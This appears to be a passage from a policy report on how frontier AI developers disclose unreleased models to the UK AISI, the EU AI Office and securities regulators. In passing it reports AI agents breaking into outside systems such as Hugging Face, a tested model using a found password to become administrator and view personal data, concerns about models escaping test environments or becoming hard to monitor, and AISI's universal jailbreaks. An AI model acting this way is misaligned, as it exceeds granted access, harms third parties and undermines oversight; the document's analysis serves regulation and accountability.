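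AISI therefore seems to have lost a few weeks of early access. This is still worrying for Britain, because neither AISI nor the companies made the decision. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the US administration was already deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The June export ban on Mythos 5 went further, since on its face it applied to the British government too. The September request was mild by comparison, but it was apparently enough to reduce AISI's early access.

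### Is consent enough?

The best argument for voluntary access is that companies share things that would be hard to specify in law. Parliament could require a developer to provide a model by a certain date, but it would be harder to require the developer's engineers to take testers' calls, explain why a filter caught one attack and missed another, and send a better snapshot a month later. A reluctant company could meet a legal duty while giving testers very little help.

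Both sides describe the work as mutually useful. AISI says it is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers secure their systems. Clark called outside testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". Companies get free testing from skilled attackers, who tell them what they found.

The government also points to results. According to its *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. This is weak evidence for the value of voluntary access, because companies had their own reasons to improve their safeguards, and AISI could still get around the safeguards of every system it tested.

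The arrangement is weak because companies face no consequences for refusing to let AISI test a model. Anthropic would not break any published commitment by releasing Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests. A company could also give AISI a model three days before launch and truthfully say that AISI had tested it.

An institute that needs a company's permission to see its next model also has some reason to be gentle about the current one. AISI's record is fairly good. It promptly published its report on the July incident, although the report embarrassed both AISI and Anthropic, and in October the two released separate investigations on the same day. A month after the first report, Anthropic left AISI out of a release. Nothing public connects the two events, but because the terms are secret, outsiders cannot rule out a connection.

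A British statute would help only partly. It could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, and it would have the most force over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. It would do little about a model that a company in California uses internally and never sells. If US law prohibited an American company from sharing a model that British law required it to share, the company would almost certainly follow US law.

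Even without a statute, AISI could publish a list of the models it received before release, with the date it got each one and whether the safeguards were off. The list could leave out the names of unreleased models, as AISI did with Derwent. The public could then see gaps like the one in September without a leak to Politico, and companies that gave AISI two days instead of six weeks would have to explain why.

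## What must developers tell the EU AI Office, and when?

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set threshold, so notice can be due while the model is still in training. No law in force in the United States or Britain requires such notice. But the Commission learns little more from it than that a large model is coming. The developer doesn't have to submit test results until it puts the model on the European market, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is never put on that market.

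### Which models count

The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks competently, and systemic risk is the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Article 51, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces in its July 2026 version, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it at least matches the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so almost every frontier model should qualify.

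In its notification, a developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 52* then lets the developer ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

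Designation could cover a capable model trained with relatively little computing power, like OpenAI's o1-mini. It is less useful for unreleased models, because the Commission has to know about a model before it can designate it.

### A notification that can fall due during training

The two-week deadline in Article 52 starts when a model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The deadline can start before the threshold is met because developers have to plan their computing in advance, according to recital 112 in the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts.

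In the earlier example, a developer approves a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in February and starts it on 1 September. On 50,000 chips, the run passes 10^25 operations after about six days. On a strict reading, though, the developer knew in February that this would happen, so the notification is due by early March. The developer could reply that plans change and that it wasn't certain until the run began. Even if that were accepted, it would have to notify by mid-September, more than three months before training ends.

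If the developer has also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, its disclosures would go roughly as follows.

| Date | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|
| Between early March and mid-September | Notification that the model will pass the threshold |
| Within about five weeks of the notification | The company's safety framework, if it has not already sent one |
| Late December, when training ends | Nothing |
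| January, when staff start using the model | Nothing |
| Mid-February, when the model goes on sale in the EU | A report on the model, or an interim version |
| Early March | The full report, if the developer first sent an interim one |

The AI Office would hear about the run at about the same time as BIS would have under its quarterly rule, or up to five months later. It would have the same problem as BIS, because it would get the evidence about what the model can do only at release.

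The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For a model above the compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a calculation is probably enough. A developer would also have to notify the Commission about a model below the threshold that turned out to match the best models, so the trigger partly depends on capability. But Article 52 does not require a developer that notified the Commission in September to write again in December if tests then show that the model can break into web browsers.

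The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Listing an unreleased model would alert its developer's rivals, so the Commission would have good reason to wait until release.

### What Articles 53 and 55 add

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open ones. Developers must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

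Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

Only the incident duty requires a developer to report information without being asked. Under the other duties, the developer can write everything down and wait for the AI Office to ask for it.

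The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but enforcement of the rules for models began on schedule, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to a question-and-answer page from the European Commission (2025). The current frontier models all came out after the 2025 date, so they don't get this extra time.

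### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code of Practice sets out documents and deadlines for meeting these broad duties. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

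In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for two main documents. The first is a safety and security framework, which explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and decides which risks are acceptable. The company must finalize it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before selling the model in the EU. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

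The other document is a report on each model, due by the time the model goes on the EU market. It covers:

- what the model can do, how the company trained it and how people are expected to use it, including in developing other models
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would change its mind
- the results of its risk assessments, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
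- reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none.

The random samples are a good idea because they give the AI Office a chance to notice when a developer has misread its own results. Five transcripts are too few to reveal rare behaviour, but the AI Office can ask for more.

If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a short interim report when it releases a model and the full report up to 15 business days later. Developers must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something seriously undermines their reasons for calling the risks acceptable.

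The company can redact the model report only where national security law requires it. If the NSA classified a model's score on its hacking benchmark, for example, an American developer could presumably leave the score out. But a request like the one the White House made in September about AISI wouldn't justify a redaction, because it isn't a law. The company may also have to publish summaries of both documents, but it can leave out trade secrets and anything that would help people defeat its safeguards.

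Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a developer's duty to report depends on whether its model is on the EU market. If none of Anthropic's partners for the preview was in the EU, the company did not owe the AI Office a report on the model, however well it could hack European software. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes a months-long wait for European access to Mythos. Anthropic did offer access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández, but it was not obliged to.

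### Reporting serious incidents

A signatory must report a serious incident to the AI Office within a period that depends on the harm. The period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
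| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. For models, the two shortest deadlines come from the Code, although the law firm BCLP attributes them to the Act. Article 55 of the Act requires only that developers report without undue delay.

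The Act's definition of a serious incident is flawed because it was written for AI *systems*, but Article 55 uses the term for *models*. A model is a set of learned parameters, and a system is the working product built around it, such as a chatbot or an agent with access to a computer. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that leads to one of the harms in the table, except cybersecurity breaches, which it does not list. The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, has criticised the Act for this mismatch.

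The mismatch would often make no difference, because a model can't hack anything until someone connects it to tools and gives it a task, which makes it part of a system. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July would meet that part of the definition. Theft of weights is harder to fit. If a spy copies a model's weights from a server, no AI system has malfunctioned and nobody has yet suffered one of the harms in Article 3(49). The Code would give a signatory five days to report the theft, but Meta, which hasn't signed it, could argue that it had no duty to report.

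The Commission's main response has been a reporting template for models with systemic risk, published in November 2025. The template follows the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Commission had also issued draft guidance on serious incidents that September, but limited it to high-risk systems and expressly left out the duty in Article 55 (European Commission, 2025). According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should reassure nervous developers, but they still have to decide for themselves whether a breach is "serious". The law firm Latham & Watkins noted in its summary of the Code that the criteria for reporting were an open question.

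OpenAI filed a serious incident report on the Hugging Face hack in 2026, but commentators disagree about whether the Act required one. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether it did. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it did, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. The Code probably settles the matter for OpenAI, because its list of serious breaches includes cyberattacks.

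OpenAI did not file a formal report about a later incident, known as "RubyGems" after a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in September, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Within about two months, OpenAI had filed a report that may not have been required, then filed none for an incident that may have required one. Even a cooperative company would find it hard to apply the current definition consistently.

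Discovering that a model has a dangerous ability is not a serious incident under either text. A developer that finds its unreleased model can shut down a power grid has nothing to report under this duty until the model, or someone using it, causes damage.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can require a developer to supply documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

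The fine for breaking the rules can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €30 billion in turnover could be fined up to €900 million, whereas SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation. Stan points out that refusing a request for information is itself an offence.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, describes the access that the AI Office can demand, which can include source code, model weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during a test. The AI Office can ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have, and more. Its formal powers are much stronger than AISI's.

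The AI Office can also make a developer switch off any logging that would show how officials are using the model. This stops the developer from learning the tests and training its next model to pass them. But with the logs off, the developer would be less able to notice an incident like AISI's in July, in which a model under test attacked real people.

If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. For example, it could keep a model off the EU market based on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act. A developer that receives preliminary findings later in a case has at least 21 days to respond in writing. These procedures are public, unlike the US framework's, so a developer can work out in advance what might follow a disclosure.

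Article 78 requires officials to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, and outside experts who test models for the Commission must accept the same duty. In formal proceedings, the Commission can ask a developer to mark what it considers secret, and may treat unmarked material as not confidential. It can also publish information over the developer's objection if the public interest outweighs secrecy, but it must give at least a week's notice.

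Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can hire outside experts, but it has to consider whether they have had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This check on independence is sensible but awkward, because many of the people who are best at testing frontier models learned by working with the companies.

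An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), makes the related complaint that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. It calls on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The AI Office has at least opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anyone who works with a model provider can use it, which makes it broader than California's protection for "covered employees". But EU law probably couldn't do much for an engineer in San Francisco who was fired for using it.

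### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it got its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The requests also covered cybersecurity and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the recipients.

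Officials became blunter in September. On the 11th, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By mid-October the AI Office was looking into the summer's break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It asked, among other things, whether the companies test their models in environments the models cannot escape. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to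 monitor.

Two companies supplied documents voluntarily, presumably to look cooperative, but still gave the AI Office less than it wanted. The AI Office could act on this, whereas AISI could only have asked again.

According to anonymous sources in a Bloomberg report, in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

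It is unclear how many notifications the Commission has received for models that were still in training, or whether it has acted on them. All publicly visible enforcement began after something had gone wrong.

### Does the Act cover a model that stays inside the company?

The text of the Act gives a developer a strong argument that the Act doesn't cover models it uses only internally. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, which means supplying them in the course of a commercial activity. A company's own use can count as "putting into service", but the Act defines that phrase only for AI systems, not models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the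 Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

The opposite argument relies more on the Act's purpose. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's "development", and the notification duty would make little sense if the Act did not cover models until they went on sale. Recital 97 exempts some models that a company uses only for internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* also offers several readings of the Act's scope that would include internal use.

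The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly close the gap. They treat a model's life as beginning with its main pre-training run, and count all the developer's later work on it, before or after it goes on the market, as part of the same model. They also treat a model as on the market if the developer uses it internally for something essential to a product or service it provides to others, or in a way that affects the rights of people in the EU.

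The Commission's case for applying the Act to unreleased models is stronger for some models than for others. Suppose a developer sells a model in Europe and then trains a stronger version that only its staff use. Under the guidelines, both versions are the same model, so the developer would have trouble arguing that the newer one falls outside the Act. The Commission also has a fairly strong case, at least on notification, when a developer trains a model from scratch and intends to sell it later.

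It is much harder to bring a model under the Act if the company trained it from scratch and never means to sell it. Suppose Anthropic trained its internal Model 2 from scratch, then used data that Model 2 generated to train a product sold in Europe. The Commission could call that use essential to the product. Anthropic could reply that it could have made the product without the data. If a company used such a model only for research in California, the Commission would have very little basis for applying the Act. Recitals and guidelines can help interpret the Act, but they can't extend it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accepts that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

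The expected investigations may test part of this. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the summer's break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to Stanciuc. Lawyers had already questioned this in October, because both incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) says the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory. Although the agents reached the real world, neither company planned the break-ins. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the models involved were versions of ones already on sale in Europe.

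If the Commission fined either company and lost in court, developers would have a ruling that the AI Office has no authority over a model until they sell it. Legislators could avoid that risk by changing the definition of "placing on the market" to include a developer's own use of a model with systemic risk. The July 2026 amendments did not change that definition.

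## Can the materiality standard of securities law be borrowed?

The laws and bills discussed so far mostly list the events that a developer must report, and every list leaves something out. California's, for example, doesn't cover the theft of a model's weights unless it leads to death or injury. US securities law has a more general test, called materiality, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Legislators could adapt this test for AI by replacing the investor with a public-safety official. But materiality only helps a company work out which facts matter, so a separate rule has to specify when the company must report them and to whom.

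### What makes a fact material

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). TSC and its buyer had asked shareholders to approve an acquisition without telling them about unfavourable information in an investment bank's letter. A lower court had treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this was too broad and required a substantial likelihood that the shareholder *would* consider the fact important, meaning that it would significantly change the "total mix" of information available. The justices worried that under a looser test, managers who feared lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

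The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to events that may never happen. The company Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. Shareholders who had sold their stock before the merger was announced sued. Basic argued that talks could not be material until the two sides had agreed on a price and structure. The Court rejected this cut-off and told judges to weigh the probability of an event against its magnitude for the company.

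Suppose a company worth $10 billion learns of two possible losses. It has a 2% chance of having to recall its main product, which would cost $5 billion, and a 90% chance of losing a $20 million lawsuit. Multiplying probability by cost gives $100 million for the recall and $18 million for the lawsuit, so the recall matters more even though it probably won't happen. The Court didn't tell companies to multiply, and an investor might give the recall even more weight than this calculation does, because a recall would wipe out half the company's value.

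The same reasoning applies to a capability that a developer suspects but has not confirmed, such as Astra's hacking ability in August 2026. A duty limited to confirmed results would have started in September, much as Basic wanted its duty to start only once a price was agreed. The suspicion could already have been material in August under the balancing test, because so much was at stake.

In 2011 the Court also refused to set a statistical cut-off, in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano*. Matrixx had received reports that users of Zicam, a cold remedy that made up about 70% of its sales, were losing their sense of smell. A district court dismissed the shareholders' case because the reports were not statistically significant, as Appellate Strategist's *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Requirement to Plead Materiality* (2011) explains. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed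 and wanted judges to consider the source, content and context of the information, according to vLex's *High Court Again Rejects Bright Line Rule For Pleading Materiality*. Matrixx had also hurt its own case with a press release suggesting that studies had cleared Zicam, when the company had done none, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality*. The law firm adds that companies still don't have to disclose every report of a bad reaction.

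This fits AI testing well, because the samples are often small, as in AISI's ten attempts per cyber range with Mythos Preview.

### Material facts that a company can keep to itself

US law doesn't require companies to disclose every material fact. The clearest recent authority is the Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil that new international pollution limits were about to make much less useful. Macquarie did not discuss this with investors. When it later announced that its storage business had shrunk, its share price fell about 41%, and Moab, an investor, sued.

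A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, required companies to discuss trends like this one. But the justices unanimously held that breaking that rule was not enough for Moab to sue under Rule 10b-5(b), the main rule against misleading investors. Rule 10b-5(b) "does not proscribe pure omissions", according to the opinion as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.*, so Moab had to show that the silence made something Macquarie had said misleading. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not mentioning that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child admitting only that he had dessert. Investors can still sue over half-truths, and the SEC can enforce its own disclosure rules.

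A US company therefore has to disclose a material fact only if a specific rule requires it or if silence would turn an earlier statement into a half-truth. The specific rules cover regular reports, sales of new shares and certain sudden events. Basic could lawfully have said "no comment" when asked about its merger.

A law that only declared dangerous capabilities "material" would therefore produce no reports. Legislators would also have to create a duty to report. Banning half-truths would help a little. For example, a developer couldn't announce that its models are unable to attack power grids while its staff were using one that could. But a developer can obey the ban by publishing less, which is already a problem with the safety frameworks companies write under California's SB 53.

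### Replacing the investor with an official

One rough version of the test for AI would treat a fact about an unreleased model as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable public-safety official would consider it important in deciding whether to act, for example by testing the model, warning hospitals or preparing for an attack. Magnitude would mean the harm to the public, regardless of the cost to the developer.

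This would remove a strange feature of the original test, which is that very large companies can leave more out because *Basic* measures an event against the company's whole business. A $100 million problem might be worth announcing at a start-up but barely noticeable at Alphabet, Google's parent, which is worth trillions of dollars. The number of people a model could hurt doesn't depend on the size of the company that owns it.

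The "total mix" would also change. If a model that anyone can download already gives expert help with a certain attack, a new model with the same skill adds little. But the developer sees only part of the mix. It doesn't know what the NSA knows about a foreign group's plans, or what a rival's unreleased model can do. Two developers might each find half of a serious problem and reasonably decide that their half was minor. Investors and companies work mostly from the same public information, so this problem is smaller in securities law.

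Estimating the probabilities is harder still. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the answer can depend on a guess.

| What an unreleased model can do | Chance of serious harm within a year | Cost if it happens | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a power grid's control software (low estimate) | 1 in 5,000 | $50 billion | $10 million |
| Attack a power grid's control software (high estimate) | 1 in 50 | $50 billion | $1 billion |
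| Write convincing scam emails | 9 in 10 | $40 million | $36 million |

The scam emails look worse on the low estimate, but the grid attack is almost 28 times worse on the high one. Two competent engineers could probably disagree by this much about an attack that nobody has yet carried out.

In securities cases, share prices help show what matters to investors. The 41% fall in Macquarie's share price was evidence that investors cared about fuel oil, and a company can study similar falls before deciding what to disclose. Public safety has no share price, and a market's reaction to a warning, like Bitcoin's fall after the December announcement about cryptography, mostly reflects what traders stand to lose. Insurance premiums may not work as a substitute either. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry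 as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

There is also no case law to rely on. The Supreme Court developed the securities standard over the 35 years from *TSC* to *Matrixx*, and reports that stay confidential would rarely reach a court. SB 53 already defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, but doesn't define "material". An agency could fill some of the gap by publishing worked examples of facts it would and wouldn't want reported.

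I think an official could still use the test without good numbers. In the example, a warning about the grid would give its operators time to fix their software, while another warning about scam emails would change very little. Asking what an official would do with the information is often a faster way to decide whether it is material than estimating a probability.

### The SEC's four-day rule for cyber incidents

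The closest thing to a working model is Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the SEC adopted in 2023. US-listed companies use the form to announce important events between their regular reports. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, a company must publicly describe its nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company.

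The four days run from the company's decision, not from the discovery. To prevent stalling, the SEC requires the company to make that decision without unreasonable delay. A company that doesn't yet know the full impact files anyway and adds the missing information later. It can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. The Attorney General can also postpone disclosure by telling the SEC in writing that it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The first postponement can last up to 30 days, and extensions can bring the total to 120 days. Any further delay requires an exemption from the SEC.

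Suppose a similar rule had applied to dangerous capabilities in 2026, with reports going to a government agency in confidence. If Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview's hacking ability material on Monday 2 March, six days after its staff got the first early version, the report would have been due that Friday, a month before the date on the public system card. If it had done so on 31 March, the report would have been due on 6 April, one day before the card's date. Anthropic could have defended either timetable by pointing to the tests it was still running. The timing of the report would therefore depend much more on how "without unreasonable delay" was interpreted than on the four-day deadline.

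Companies seem to have responded to Item 1.05 by reporting cautiously. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules* counts 80 cyber-related 8-K filings by 54 companies between December 2023 and early 2025, of which only 26 used Item 1.05. The site is not an especially strong source, but the pattern is plausible. In January 2024, Microsoft used Item 1.05 to report that Russian state hackers had read senior executives' emails, but said the incident had not materially affected its operations. That May, an SEC official asked companies to use a different item for incidents they had not judged material, because investors might otherwise misread the disclosures.

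AT&T's 2024 data breach shows how the postponement works. In April, the company learned that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its wireless customers. The Justice Department approved a delay in May and another in June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July, 12 weeks after learning of the theft. The government could use that time because AT&T had told it early. A confidential report on an AI model could leave out the public announcement, which is the slower and riskier part of the process.

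In May 2025, bank trade associations petitioned the SEC to rescind the rule. LexBlog reports that several members of Congress had also complained about its ambiguity and short deadlines. The associations repeated the request in April 2026 in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). As a fallback, they proposed narrowing the rule and protecting companies from liability for predictions in their cyber disclosures, according to Free Writings, a legal blog. ICBA (2026), which represents community banks, summarises their argument that published operational details can guide attackers.

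That argument seems weak against the technical content of a filing, since Item 1.05 lets companies leave out the details most useful to attackers. It is stronger against announcing that a company is under attack before it has recovered. Neither version applies much to a report that only a few officials can read, as long as they keep it secure.

If someone stole the weights of an unreleased model from a listed developer, the company would almost certainly judge the theft material and have to announce it within four business days under Item 1.05. Investors could learn about a theft that SB 53 would not require the company to report to California. But Item 1.05 covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or information. It would probably not cover a model breaking into another organisation, or the discovery that a model can do so.

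### Europe's broader duty and its new exception

In the EU, by contrast, Article 17 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires a company whose securities trade on an EU market to publish "inside information" as soon as possible. This is precise, non-public information about the company that would probably have a significant effect on its share price. A company can't stay silent, as Macquarie did, just because no specific item on a form applies.

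The company can delay, though, if it has a legitimate interest in waiting, can keep the information confidential, and has not said anything publicly that the information contradicts. If the information leaks, the company has to publish quickly. Once it publishes, it has to tell the regulator that it delayed, and may have to explain in writing how it met the conditions. Under Item 1.05, by contrast, a company that has judged an incident material needs the Attorney General's support to delay.

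Long processes have been difficult to handle. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a Daimler chief executive who had discussed resigning months before the company announced it. The Court held that a step towards an event can itself be inside information. Companies then had to assess every stage of a merger negotiation and either publish it or justify a delay. A 2024 amendment, in effect since 5 June 2026, requires companies to publish only the final event. They must still keep the earlier steps confidential, and insiders can't trade on them.

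Training a model is also a long process with many intermediate steps, so a developer could argue for the same exception. That argument would be reasonable for routine snapshots and exploratory versions, because an agency would gain little from a report on each one.

But unlike an unfinished merger, which has no effect outside the meeting room, an unfinished model can already write working attack code. By the reasoning behind the EU amendment, the first early version of Mythos Preview would have been an intermediate step, and its launch in April would have been the final event. A model that stays internal might never have a final event. The EU also made the change partly because news of deals that later collapse can mislead investors. A security official, however, can use a message like "We suspect this, but we are still testing." An intermediate version should probably count as an event in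 its own right when tests show a dangerous ability that the developer's earlier models lacked.

### What listed developers tell investors

Several of the largest frontier developers now have public shareholders. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has been listed for years, as have Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

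OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence are both private. In June, OpenAI submitted confidential paperwork for a listing but said it might wait, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. A disclosure system that depends on share listings would miss both companies and give others a reason to stay private.

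The most detailed filing is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document a company submits before it first sells shares to the public. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts that part at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's equivalent.

Some of the warnings would interest a security official. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical, biological or other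 weapons. Nolan quotes a warning that misaligned behaviour in models used internally could undermine the company's safety research or introduce vulnerabilities into future models. Anthropic added that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned.

These warnings describe kinds of danger, but an official reading them would not learn which internal model was involved, how it had scored or what the company planned to do with it. Anthropic gave the public more such detail in its August risk report, which described the unreleased Model 2. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios noted.

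Mills calls the S-1 unusually candid, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down the danger considerably to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Both could be right, since few companies mention human extinction in a prospectus and Anthropic's chief executive has said much more alarming things elsewhere.

Courts do punish the common vagueness of describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Alphabet's next quarterly reports told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue, partly because describing a risk this way can mislead people. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A listed developer should therefore check whether any of its models has already escaped control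 when it warns that they "could" do so.

A harder case would be the reports in late November that Anthropic might be unable to contain its strongest internal models. An investor would probably consider it important that a company could not safely sell its best product, especially if it had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing. Anthropic had warned in its filing that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. A court might have to decide, on behalf of people who had bought shares, whether such a general warning was enough.

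Investors' interests can also conflict with the public's. When Anthropic withheld Mythos in April, Fortune (2026) suggested that the decision could benefit a company preparing to sell shares. A frightening capability can be good news for shareholders because it shows that the company is ahead of its competitors. Investors may also dislike caution. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises them to test whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority if the company missed a revenue target. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, proposes a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. This is close to the recast version of materiality, but a document published once, before a share sale, would be too slow and too public for warnings about a new model.

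### Who would apply the standard?

The best argument for a materiality standard is that it covers dangers that nobody thought to list. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in internet cryptography. Almost any security official would have considered the discovery important, but the incident definitions in SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the EU AI Act would probably not have covered it, because no one had been hurt, no one had stolen any weights and no model had escaped.

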